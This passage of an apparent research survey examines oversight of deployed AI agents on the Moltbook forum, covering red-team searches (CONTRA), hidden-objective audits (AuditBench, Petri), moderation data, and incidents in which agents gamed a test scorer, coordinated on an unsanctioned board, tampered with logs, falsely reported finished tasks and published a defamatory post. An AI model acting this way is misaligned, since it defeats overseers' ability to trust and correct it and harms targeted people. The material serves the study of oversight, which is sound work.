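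Designers can also restrict who edits what. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the Columbia team barred its agents from writing to SOUL.md to prevent the drift Shambaugh described. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, is less strict. Each agent works from its own copy of a shared personality and may edit that copy freely, but only a person can publish changes to the shared version, which keeps one agent's edits from reaching the others. An inspector would still have to read each agent's copy, because it may no longer match the shared version.

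### What fixed checks can find

Software can read far more files than a person can. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 31 fixed checks on 138,133 public skill files. Some checks look for passwords left in the text, commands that delete files without asking, or instructions that override others. At least one check found a defect in 91.8 percent of the files, but the most common defects were ordinary, such as a description that doesn't explain when to use the skill.

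Zhang and colleagues tested each check on one example with the defect it was meant to detect and one without it. These tests show that the checks work on clear cases, but not how often they give wrong results on real files. A fixed check can find a dangerous command without showing whether an agent would ever run it. Deliberate attacks seem to be rare in public skills. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108, or about 0.4 percent.

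### CONTRA: ordinary files that lead to harm

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, looked for harm that needs no attacker. They wanted to know whether an owner could write apparently harmless files that lead an agent to misuse a skill. They took the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public repository, and had a language model suggest harmful actions that an agent could take with each. After they dropped the mildest, 1,590 actions remained. For each action, their program searches as follows:

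1. It starts with a fresh OpenClaw configuration and an ordinary task.
2. A language model proposes five variations, each of which changes one file. It has instructions not to request the harmful action or use tricks such as hidden instructions.
3. Each version of the agent runs in a simulation with imitation tools, so it cannot do any real damage.
4. A judge model reads the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, and decides whether it took the harmful action. A second rating excludes cases in which the user had authorised it.
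5. The program saves each configuration with a score for how close it came, then starts another round from one of them, usually a promising one. It stops at the first success or after 25 rounds.

The search succeeded for 39.2 percent of the actions, and at least once for 75.1 percent of the skills. Successful configurations differed from the default in 2.5 files on average. For example, a checklist item about watching for signs of extreme weather was enough to make an agent with a weather skill issue unfounded warnings.

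These percentages do not mean that three-quarters of popular skills will cause harm in ordinary use. The program could try 125 configurations for each action. If every configuration had the same independent 0.4 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.996^125 ≈ 39 percent

This is roughly the rate that Nöther and colleagues found. In practice the chances must vary between actions, because successful searches took eight rounds on average and would have taken about twelve if the chances were equal. The program was also searching for harm, so an owner who writes a file for another reason would probably cause harm less often.

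A separate judge classified 91.8 percent of the successful configurations as benign, meaning they contained neither a direct request for the harmful action nor a manipulative technique. This definition is narrow. In one published case, the altered personality file described asking for confirmation before installing software as unnecessary noise. A careful inspector might well object to that line even though it mentions no harmful goal.

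The search found a harmful configuration for 80 of the 100 most downloaded skills, while ClawHub's own scan flagged 38 and the malware scanner VirusTotal flagged 15. Nöther and colleagues acknowledge that the scanners have a different purpose, which is to detect malicious content in the skill itself, but the comparison still shows that a clean scan is weak evidence of how an agent will use a skill. When users directly told agents to take the harmful action, the agents did so in only 1.3 percent of cases. The models evidently recognised many of the actions as harmful when asked for them directly, but a series of ordinary instructions could still lead the models to take them.

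Nöther and colleagues found that HEARTBEAT.md had changed in 68.7 percent of the successful configurations. This alone does not show that the file is especially dangerous, because the search may have changed it just as often in configurations that failed. They also found that agents on a timed visit rarely asked the user for confirmation. Their main test used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, and success rates with four other open-weight models ranged from 32.5 to 75.3 percent. They did not test the leading commercial models, which may ask for confirmation more often.

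### Inferring goals from conduct

An outsider who cannot read Wren's files can still read its posts, but different causes could produce the same posts. If many posts are about consciousness, Wren may write them because they win votes, because talk of memory gives it a chance to mention Daybook, or because its underlying model tends to produce them whatever its files contain.

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) examines this problem using agents whose profiles the researchers set in advance. Motivations, such as a desire for wealth, produced distinguishable patterns of action. Belief systems were harder to identify from actions, since an agent that helps another may be altruistic, expect a favour in return, or be building an alliance. These agents kept to their profiles over thousands of decisions. A Moltbook agent with several written objectives and a file it can edit would be harder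 to interpret.

An observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if certain strong assumptions hold. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists these assumptions and describes them as unlikely to hold for language-model agents. The observer must be able to see everything relevant and design new situations for the agent. The agent must always choose the best way to reach its goal, and do so equally well in situations it has never met. Wren could fail the last two requirements just by misjudging what readers like. If it wants karma but wrongly expects posts about consciousness to win votes, an observer who sees only the poor results may conclude that it doesn't care about karma.

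An experiment can still rule out some explanations by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same.

| Change | If Wren seeks karma | If Wren promotes Daybook | If the model favours the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide vote counts and remove notes about past votes | Fewer posts about consciousness | No change | No change |
| Delete the line about Daybook | No change | Fewer posts about consciousness | No change |
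| Change the underlying model but keep the files | Little change | Little change | The subject may disappear |

The test has to remove Wren's notes as well as the vote counts, because Wren may have saved a reminder that such posts do well. Even then, it could use the number of comments as a substitute for votes. A stronger test would give Wren made-up scores that favour another subject, such as gardening. If Wren starts writing about gardening, and returns to its earlier subject when the scores change back, the scores are very likely the cause.

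More than one explanation may be true. If votes and Daybook each provide enough reason to write about consciousness, removing only one will change nothing, and the inspector may wrongly dismiss both. Testing all eight combinations of the three conditions, with two versions of each, avoids this mistake.

Each configuration also needs enough posts. Suppose 20 of 40 posts are about consciousness when Wren can see its scores, and 16 of 40 when it cannot. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

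√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points, so chance could easily explain it. With ten copies of Wren in each condition, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points if the posts were independent. It would be larger in practice, because posts by the same copy tend to resemble each other.

Outsiders cannot run these experiments on Moltbook. Only the owner can change Wren's files or model, and only the platform operator can hide its scores. An owner could lend a researcher a copy of the agent to run on a private forum, but the copy would read different posts from those Wren reads.

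### Auditing the underlying model

If Wren keeps writing about consciousness under every version of its files, the next thing to inspect is the model. Researchers test methods for finding learned tendencies in auditing games, where one group trains a model to have a secret objective and another group tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how others score its work, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model with auditing tools without knowing the objective, and three found it.

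A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards its members know the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time, and built 56 models for it to examine. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned from sample conversations, others from 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, a method inspired by the work of Marks and colleagues.
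2. They prompted a model to confess, removed the secret from its confessions, and trained each version to give the cleaned answers. Half of the versions learned only from the cleaned answers. The other half also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.
3. The investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.
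4. Another model checked whether any of the guesses was right.

The investigator could chat with the model in every condition and had one extra tool in most of them. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool.

| Tool | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Ask questions and set the model's instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The model continues raw text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
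| User sampling, with generated prompts | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The tool supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The investigator reads about earlier automated tests of the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, uncovered a behaviour that chat rarely revealed. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The users it wrote claimed to work there. The investigator then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

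More access to the model did not always help the investigator. Honesty steering requires the model's weights, but models altered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed false leads. Text completion was no better than chat when the investigator had to write its own prompts, and in two-thirds of those runs the investigator never used the tool. Results from text completion improved only when another model generated a varied set of prompts.

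The training method mattered at least as much as the tool. Average success was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents and then only on cleaned answers. It was 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations, with confessions as examples of what to avoid. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group more closely resembles models whose tendencies arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model.

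The scoring is also generous. An investigator that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones succeeds, but a real auditor with the same list would not know which guess to believe. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

### Audits of current models

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested more recent models with Petri, a tool that automates a whole audit. An auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates the tools and tries to elicit a particular behaviour from the target model. Judge models then score the conversation from 1 to 10. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers planned 20 audits for each of the four auditor-target pairs in each condition. They had to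 exclude both pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor from the analysis of compliance with harmful requests, because safeguards blocked calls to that model in two of the three conditions.

Scores for reward hacking depended heavily on what the auditor was given to read. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, access to a real software project reduced the average from 4.8 to 1.3 with one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 with the other. Records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Scores rose almost as much in a follow-up experiment where the auditors received only the benchmark's abstract, which summarised its purpose and method, so the records were not the main reason for the increase.

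The abstract may have helped by explaining what kind of situation leads models to cheat. If so, the low scores without it came from an auditor that lacked this information, and they are poor evidence that the target rarely cheats. But Slater and colleagues also found that the increase from the records disappeared when they framed the same behaviour differently, and that neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. A Petri score therefore depends on the auditor and its instructions as well as the target, so scores from two audits are comparable only if both used the same auditor and instructions.

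Another problem with applying such an audit to an agent is that its owner can change the model at any time. Rathbun's owner switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An audit of one of those models would have covered only part of the agent's activity. The model may also behave differently with a personality file in its context. An auditor examining Wren should load Wren's files and memory before starting, and repeat the audit when the owner changes the model.

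### Reading the reasoning

A reasoning trace is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or uses a tool. Visitors to Moltbook see only the finished post. The agent's owner may find the trace in the agent's logs if the company that runs the model supplies it, but the company may supply only a summary or nothing.

A trace can suggest an explanation that the post does not. If Wren's trace mentions that last week's post about consciousness did well, an inspector has a reason to test the karma explanation first. Traces can also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. The judge in CONTRA reads them along with the agent's messages and tool calls. Since the judge always received all three, Nöther and colleagues cannot say how much the traces contributed. They could find out by having it assess the same runs without the traces.

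In its reasoning trace, a model can give a sensible reason that had no effect on what it did, or leave out one that did. Shapira and colleagues saw a related problem in agents' messages to users. In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. For example, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. An inspector should check both reasoning traces and messages to users against the record of tool calls and files.

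Training can make omissions more likely. The models in AuditBench learned to stop confessing to a behaviour but continued to show it. Similarly, if a developer penalised a model for mentioning a forbidden aim in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning the aim while still pursuing it, which would make its traces look better. AuditBench tested answers to questions, so it only suggests that this could happen with traces.

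A target's silence about being tested is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the experiments by Slater and colleagues, the judges mostly gave the lowest possible score for signs that the target knew it was in a test. The targets may not have recognised the test, or they may have recognised it without mentioning it.

An inspector can check a trace with the same kind of experiment that separates explanations of conduct. If Wren's traces often mention votes but its posts stay the same when the votes are hidden or invented, the votes were probably not the reason for the posts. The inspector can also test for omissions by adding a cue. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts Wren writes are about dreams, and the number rises to 40 when the inspector adds a note to its context claiming that such posts are popular. The note is responsible for about 30 of those 40 posts. If only 12 traces mention the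 note, at least 18 of the 30 posts it caused have traces that omit it.

### From one agent to a population

Even a thorough inspection of Wren would not show what happens when thousands of similar agents read each other's posts. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues found group preferences that tests of single agents without a history would have missed. Shapira and colleagues document unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. The Columbia team studied its agents one at a time and leaves to future research whether agents with similar personality files form cliques or vote for each other.

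A small difference in how agents behave can determine what happens to the whole group. Suppose each agent follows a harmful instruction in a stranger's post 1 percent of the time, and reposts the instruction whenever it does. If 200 agents read each post, every copy leads to two more on average, and the instruction spreads. At a rate of 0.4 percent, every copy leads to an average of only 0.8 more, and the instruction dies out.

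An audit could easily fail to tell these two cases apart. In 100 independent trials, an auditor would see no failures 37 percent of the time at the higher rate (0.99 to the 100th power) and 67 percent of the time at the lower one. Agents that share a model may also fail together, so a post that deceives one of them could deceive most of the others, even if the average failure rate across different posts is low. The number of agents that read each copy depends on Moltbook's feed, which an auditor cannot learn about by examining the agent.

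## What can people who only watch see and change?

Anyone can read Moltbook, but a reader who finds a leaked password there cannot reply to warn the agent that posted it. Overseeing an agent requires seeing a post, working out what it means while there is still time to act, and having the power to act on it, but different people hold these abilities.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
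|---|---|---|
| Visitor or outside researcher | Public posts, votes and profiles | Contact the owner or Moltbook, or publish what they found |
| Owner | Their own agent's files, memory and logs | Change the agent or switch it off |
| Platform operator | The activity of every account on the site | Limit, hide or delete posts, block accounts, change the checklist |
| Company that runs the model | The text the agent sends to the model | Refuse to serve the account |

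Moltbook can stop an agent from posting, but the agent will keep running on its owner's machine, with whatever access to email and files the owner gave it. The company that provides the agent's model can also stop the agent, but only until the owner switches to another model.

Visitors still have some indirect influence. For example, Moltbook secured its open database within hours of a report from researchers at Wiz, who had no special authority over the site.

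### The reading load

A rough estimate of the time needed to read everything starts from the 10,000 or so posts a day that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report for autumn 2026. It assumes 50,000 comments a day, 464 characters per post, 339 per comment, six characters per word including the space, and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

(10,000 × 464 + 50,000 × 339) / 6 ≈ 3.6 million words

3.6 million / 240 ≈ 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours

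About 31 people would have to read for eight hours every day to keep up. The assumed post length of 77 words is plausible, because word counts from Zerhoudi and colleagues imply an average of about 80. The figures for comments are less certain. Reading everything would take about 170 hours a day with 30,000 daily comments, and about 370 with 80,000. On the busiest day in February, when agents wrote 2.2 million comments, the comments alone would have taken about 8,600 hours to read.

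People can estimate how common something is on a site by reading a random sample. Reading 400 posts and comments takes about an hour and 40 minutes. If a tenth of them are scams, the share on the whole site is probably between 7 and 13 percent. But sampling is a poor way to find rare items. If five of the day's 60,000 posts and comments contained stolen passwords, a random sample of 400 would miss all five 97 percent of the time.

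The speed of replies also makes oversight difficult. In Moltbook's first 40 days, only 40 percent of posts received any comments, and the median first comment on those posts arrived after 55 seconds. A tenth of first comments arrived within six seconds and 81 percent within five minutes. A person can read an average post in about 20 seconds, but to finish before the first reply they would usually have to open it almost as soon as it appeared. A moderator who reached each post a day later would find the discussion nearly over. The site is quieter now, so replies may be slower.

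### Numbers that change

A visitor also can't rely on the vote counts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected the posts that agents published up to 31 January. The most popular, "A Message from Shellraiser", had 316,857 upvotes, about 25 times the number of agents that had posted anything or created a submolt by then. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data cover the same days and five more weeks, but no post in them has more than 7,858 upvotes.

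Moltbook may have corrected the counts or deleted the posts in between. Either way, the votes probably did not come from hundreds of thousands of separate agents. Jiang and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that stories of power and wealth dominate agents' attention. Someone may instead have inflated the scores, which would then reflect what that person wanted visitors to see.

### How Moltbook moderates

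Schlicht initially left much of the day-to-day moderation to his own AI agent. The published measurements don't separate the agent's decisions from those of people or fixed software rules, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate it was.

People who only watch can see some of what moderation missed. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data include a spam flag, apparently set by Moltbook, on 131,657 posts. But m/general alone contained about 533,000 token-minting messages. Even if every flagged post was one of these, about three-quarters of them went unflagged.

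Agents hardly moderate one another. They downvoted 0.016 percent of the comments in that data. Over the eight months that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia studied, downvotes stayed at 0.31 percent of votes on posts, compared with a typical 10 to 20 percent on Reddit.

Jiang and colleagues report that agents consistently downvote posts that demand unsafe actions. Their list of the ten most downvoted posts contains one clear example, a post with 100 downvotes whose author dared other agents to run a command. This suggests that agents can reject such a post, but one case does not show that they do so consistently.

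Leaked credentials also stayed on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched for text that looked like login details and found 55 different passwords, 12 login tokens and a few keys for cloud and payment services. None of the keys they could test worked, but some were already several days old when tested and may have worked when the agents posted them. The researchers could not test the passwords because the posts gave too little information about the accounts. Moltbook did not reliably filter out such text, but the search does not show that anyone lost money or data.

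The owner of a key leaked on the forum has to cancel it. Deleting it from the forum is not enough, because other agents may have saved it and public copies of Moltbook's data may include it. A visitor who notices the leak can try to reach the owner through the X account linked to the agent, if there is one.

### How much of the content is harmful?

Two studies measured harmful content with the same five labels. Jiang and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany devised the labels, and Zerhoudi and colleagues at Passau applied them to a much larger collection.

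| | Jiang and colleagues (CISPA) | Zerhoudi and colleagues (Passau) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To 31 January | To 9 March |
| Texts | 44,376 posts | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments |
| Labelling method | GPT-5.2, checked against 381 posts that two people had labelled | Similarity to the posts in the CISPA study |
| Reported accuracy | 91.86% on the 381 posts | None |
| Safe | 73.0% | 39.2% |
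| Edgy: irony or mild provocation | 8.4% | 33.3% |
| Toxic: insults, harassment, hate speech | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative: for example, appeals to fear or demands for obedience | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Malicious: for example, scams or attempts to obtain secrets | 1.4% | 7.2% |

The last three labels add up to 18.6 percent in the CISPA study and 27.6 percent in the Passau study, but their individual shares moved in different directions.

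Even people found the labels hard to apply. When the two CISPA annotators first labelled 100 posts for toxicity, their Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the difficult cases, refined the definitions and reached 0.71 on the remaining posts in the sample.

For comparison with GPT-5.2's accuracy, a program that called every post safe would be right about 73 percent of the time. If 1.4 percent of posts were malicious, the 381 posts would include only about five, too few to measure how well the model recognises such posts.

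In the CISPA study, 61 percent of all harmful posts come from a single hour, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January. The study counts 4,995 harmful posts in that hour, 66.7 percent of everything posted. Without that hour, the harmful share of posts falls from 18.6 to 8.8 percent and the toxic share from 10.4 to 1.8 percent, which makes the low toxic share in the Passau study unsurprising.

Jiang and colleagues found that busier hours contained a larger share of harmful posts, and they compare the agents to people who lose their individual judgment in a crowd. But a single account can make an hour both busy and harmful without affecting any other agent. They also found that one agent, Hackerclaw, had published 4,535 nearly identical posts with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". The number of toxic posts rose from 35 in one hour to 3,987 in the next, and Hackerclaw's posts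 probably explain most of that peak. Moltbook's instructions allowed one post every 30 minutes, but Hackerclaw posted every few seconds, so the server evidently did not enforce the limit.

The Passau figures have a different weakness, because the labelling method can overcount rare labels. The researchers converted each text into an embedding and grouped the CISPA posts under each label into 20 clusters. They then gave each new text the label of the cluster with the closest centre. The 633 malicious posts produced as many centres as the 32,399 safe ones, so a harmless text may be closest to a malicious centre and get the wrong label.

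The CISPA study labels 6.3 percent of economic posts malicious, while the Passau study labels 48.5 percent of economic posts and comments that way. Scams may have multiplied in February, or the Passau method may mislabel honest posts about tokens, which use many of the same words as scams. Running the Passau method on the original 44,376 posts would show how often it reproduces their labels.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also write that two human experts labelled all 44,376 of those posts. But according to the CISPA study, people labelled 381 and GPT-5.2 labelled the rest, so any mistakes the model made carried over into the Passau results.

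In the Passau study, ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5 percent of everything labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. Those ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so other agents' votes did almost nothing to discourage them. If the labels are roughly right, the platform operator could have removed about a fifth of the harmful content by blocking ten accounts.

### Can observers believe what agents report?

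Some Moltbook posts look like records of attacks on computers and include program output. Readers cannot tell whether anyone ran the programs or a language model invented the output. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a group of 15 posts in which the same command failed each time with the same error. If these records are real, someone was repeating a mistake rather than breaking into anything.

Shapira and colleagues could check their agents' reports against the machines the agents ran on, and found several that were false. They also saw an agent misjudge what its own action had achieved. It had to keep an email confidential but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check that the information was gone. It lost the use of its email without achieving its goal.

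These cases show that an agent's confident report can be wrong even when nobody instructed it to deceive. A model can produce the sentence "I have deleted the file" because that is how such conversations usually end. The cases do not show how often agents give false reports, because the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and the paper presents eleven representative failures along with some attempts that did not succeed.

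When an agent on Moltbook describes something it has done, visitors see only its post. To confirm that it repaired a server or paid another agent, they would need the server's logs or a payment record. A platform operator could help by recording actions on its own site, such as deletions and votes, and showing that record beside the agent's claim. It could not do the same for actions on the computer of the agent's owner.

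### A control room for simulated towns

Researchers have built better controls for simulations than visitors have on any live platform. Luo and Guan (2026), in *GOD*, describe a program from Huawei whose name stands for "Govern, Observe, and Direct". It shows a simulated town of language-model agents on a map. The operator can pause the simulation, advance it one step at a time and replay earlier steps. There are also two commands in ordinary language:

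- **Ask** puts a question to one agent, a group or the whole town without changing anything in it.
- **Intervene** changes what happens in the next step. The operator can send agents to the library, for example, or announce that a nearby volcano has erupted.

The program stores each command beside the step it affected, so another researcher can see what the operator did and what happened next.

Luo and Guan mainly tested whether the software carried out the interventions. They ran a simulated campus with 22 agents 15 times and intervened in 14 of the runs. Of 84 agents ordered to go somewhere, 78 had the right place recorded as their location or destination. The other six were ordered to a gymnasium that the map treated as unreachable. Movement orders go straight to the software that plans routes, so this result shows little about whether the agents' model follows instructions.

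Announcements had a less consistent effect. The researchers looked for signs of each event in the agents' recorded behaviour over the next two steps and in interviews with some of the agents, and found them in 212 of 308 cases. In one run, the program recorded that six agents had accepted a notice for staff, but none of them showed any sign of it in the next two steps. An operator who saw only the confirmation would have thought the intervention had worked.

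The controls also failed at first. The program treated some announcements as movement orders because the Chinese character for "arrive" also occurs in the words for "receive" and "visit". The researchers corrected this and repeated the six affected runs. An emergency command needs the same kind of testing before anyone relies on it.

Answers to the Ask command matched the saved location or action in 169 of 182 cases. The command is therefore useful for finding out where an agent is, but this doesn't show that an agent's explanation of why it went there is true. Luo and Guan did not test whether people can use the control room effectively, so nobody knows whether it would help an operator notice a problem sooner. Moltbook would be harder to control, because its agents run on thousands of separate machines and do not wait for an operator to advance the clock.

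### The message board nobody had approved

A company with full access to its agents can still notice too late what they are doing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work alone. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

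The agents mostly wrote about how to cheat. Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), a Russian account of the findings, explains that OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks took up 93 percent of the discussion. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept false solutions, and used the words HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other.

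The agents also divided up the work. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes one agent that issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received a task often passed parts of it to others. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work from this coordinator, directly or through another agent.

This is much closer cooperation than researchers have found on Moltbook. The agents were all taking the same kind of test, so a trick one discovered could help the rest. Moltbook's agents rarely have a common task or a reason to return to the same discussion.

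The logs contained more than the messages did. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes one agent's private reasoning: "We should obey collective". The agent first tried to delay, then ran an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Someone reading only the board could have seen the request and the result but not the hesitation. A separate summary by Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs, so investigators need copies that agents cannot change.

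People were slow to recognise what was happening. The dates below come from Xakep and Shivam.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message asking for a file, and others begin to answer |
| 4 July | The service that carries the messages stops working because of the agents' activity |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing after rebuilding the service and withdrawing the agents' credentials |
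| 8 July | Agents start a new board, and more than 50 find it within hours |
| Days after the attack ends | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |

More than seven weeks passed between the first message and the breakdown. OpenAI then interrupted the agents, but a new board appeared the day after testing resumed. The agents still faced the same test and had a reason to share what they found.

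The investigators also had too much to read. The agents exchanged as many items on the whole board as Moltbook, at 60,000 posts and comments a day, produces in about 28 hours, and the investigators had to examine the agents' reasoning and actions as well. Mother Jones reports that they considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. A second model from another company, or people reading a random sample, would provide some check on its conclusions.

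Agents can also go unnoticed in public. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to a web research task. Anyone could read the pages, but people had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade. The analysts believe these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

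The wiki's moderators deleted some of the pages. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out, and the analysts think the company probably intervened. The analysts could recover most of the messages from the wiki's edit history but couldn't see the agents' reasoning, so they are cautious about drawing conclusions about the agents' motives.

METR calls for independent investigators to have deep access after such incidents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants them to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators' findings could therefore help prevent later incidents, but others would have to stop the one under way.

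### Watching or intervening

Leaving agents alone lets researchers study the agents' behaviour without having to separate it from the effects of a moderator's decisions. Moltbook's frequent rule changes in February show how hard it can be to separate the two. Watching also takes few resources and can't silence a harmless agent by mistake.

But Moltbook's record was never free of interference. The operator deleted tens of thousands of posts, and owners could change their agents at any time. Watching without intervening also tends to burden others more than the people who watch. In July, Hugging Face had to deal with much of the harm from OpenAI's late response.

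The need for evidence is a better reason to keep records than to leave agents running. Before an operator removes a post or blocks an account, it can save the text, the time, the votes and the reason for its decision. It can exclude copies that contain passwords or personal details from public datasets. Researchers would then know what the operator removed, which they often had to guess on Moltbook.

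Mistakes are a stronger objection to intervention. Suppose that 143 of a day's 10,000 posts are malicious, the same share as in the CISPA study, and that a detection program catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other posts. It would flag about 129 malicious posts and 493 harmless ones. If the operator automatically deleted every flagged post, it would remove nearly four harmless posts for every malicious one.

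If the program only held those posts for review, a person could read all 622 in less than three and a half hours. A harmless agent's post would be delayed but not lost. This is a reason to start with measures that are easy to reverse. The operator could slow an account that posts every few seconds, pause one that asks other agents for passwords, and block it permanently only after a person has looked at the record. The server could have limited Hackerclaw's flood without any judgment about content, by enforcing the posting limit already in the instructions.

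An operator could also misuse these powers, for example by deleting posts that make the site look bad or pausing agents that criticise it. If it published a log of its interventions, outsiders could check for such misuse. The agents' owners would also need a way to appeal.

A platform operator could test its controls by running drills. It could publish a harmless post that imitates an attempt to collect passwords, then measure how long someone takes to notice it, understand it and pause the account. If that takes an hour and agents reply within five minutes, then in a real attack the replies would already be on the site, and agents that followed the instruction would already have sent their passwords. The operator would then know that it needs to hold such posts automatically, because adding human readers would not make the response fast enough.

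## Who answers for what an agent does?

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed a request from the AI agent MJ Rathbun to change the library's code. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts.

Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib requires a person to take part in new code contributions and because he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing the problem than it would have taken him to fix it. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making, because the gain in speed depended too much on the machine.

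Shambaugh says the post contained invented facts and was meant to shame him into accepting the code. By his informal count, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his side. He was the target of the attack, but his count suggests that the post could harm his reputation whether or not a person had chosen to write it.

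### What the owner admits

The agent's public record on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, shows activity at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The record shows that a program kept working through three nights, but not whether the owner sent an instruction shortly before the post, which Shambaugh accepts is still unclear.

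The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog about the work, so that the owner could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent told the owner about someone's comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

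The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. But the statement reproduced in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* also includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing. Without that word, the owner is admitting to having directed what the agent said, and nobody can question the owner about it because the statement is anonymous.

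The agent's personality file had rules against obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." It also had an instruction to tell the user about any change to the file. The owner does not know when two of the more combative lines were added. Either the agent made the change without reporting it, the owner missed the report, or the owner wrote the lines and forgot. The owner says their only response to the agent's report of angry reactions was "you should act more professional". The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the owner kept the agent running for six more days without explaining why.

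### Who could have prevented it?

Up to five parties can contribute to what an agent does. They differ in what they could have expected, what they could have changed and what evidence they hold.

| Party | Could foresee | Could control | Could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | That an agent publishing without review might attack someone | Files, permissions, approval of posts, the off switch | What the owner typed and which files the agent used, if the records survive |
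| Model developer | That some agents would produce personal attacks, though not which ones | Training, refusals, access to its service | The text that reached its own model |
| Author of the agent software | That self-edited files and unsupervised publishing could go wrong | Default settings and templates | What each version of the software did by default |
| Skill author | What the skill's instructions are likely to cause | The text of the skill | Published versions of the skill |
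| Platform operator | Floods, scams and abuse on its site | Accounts, limits, deletion | Posts, times and login records |

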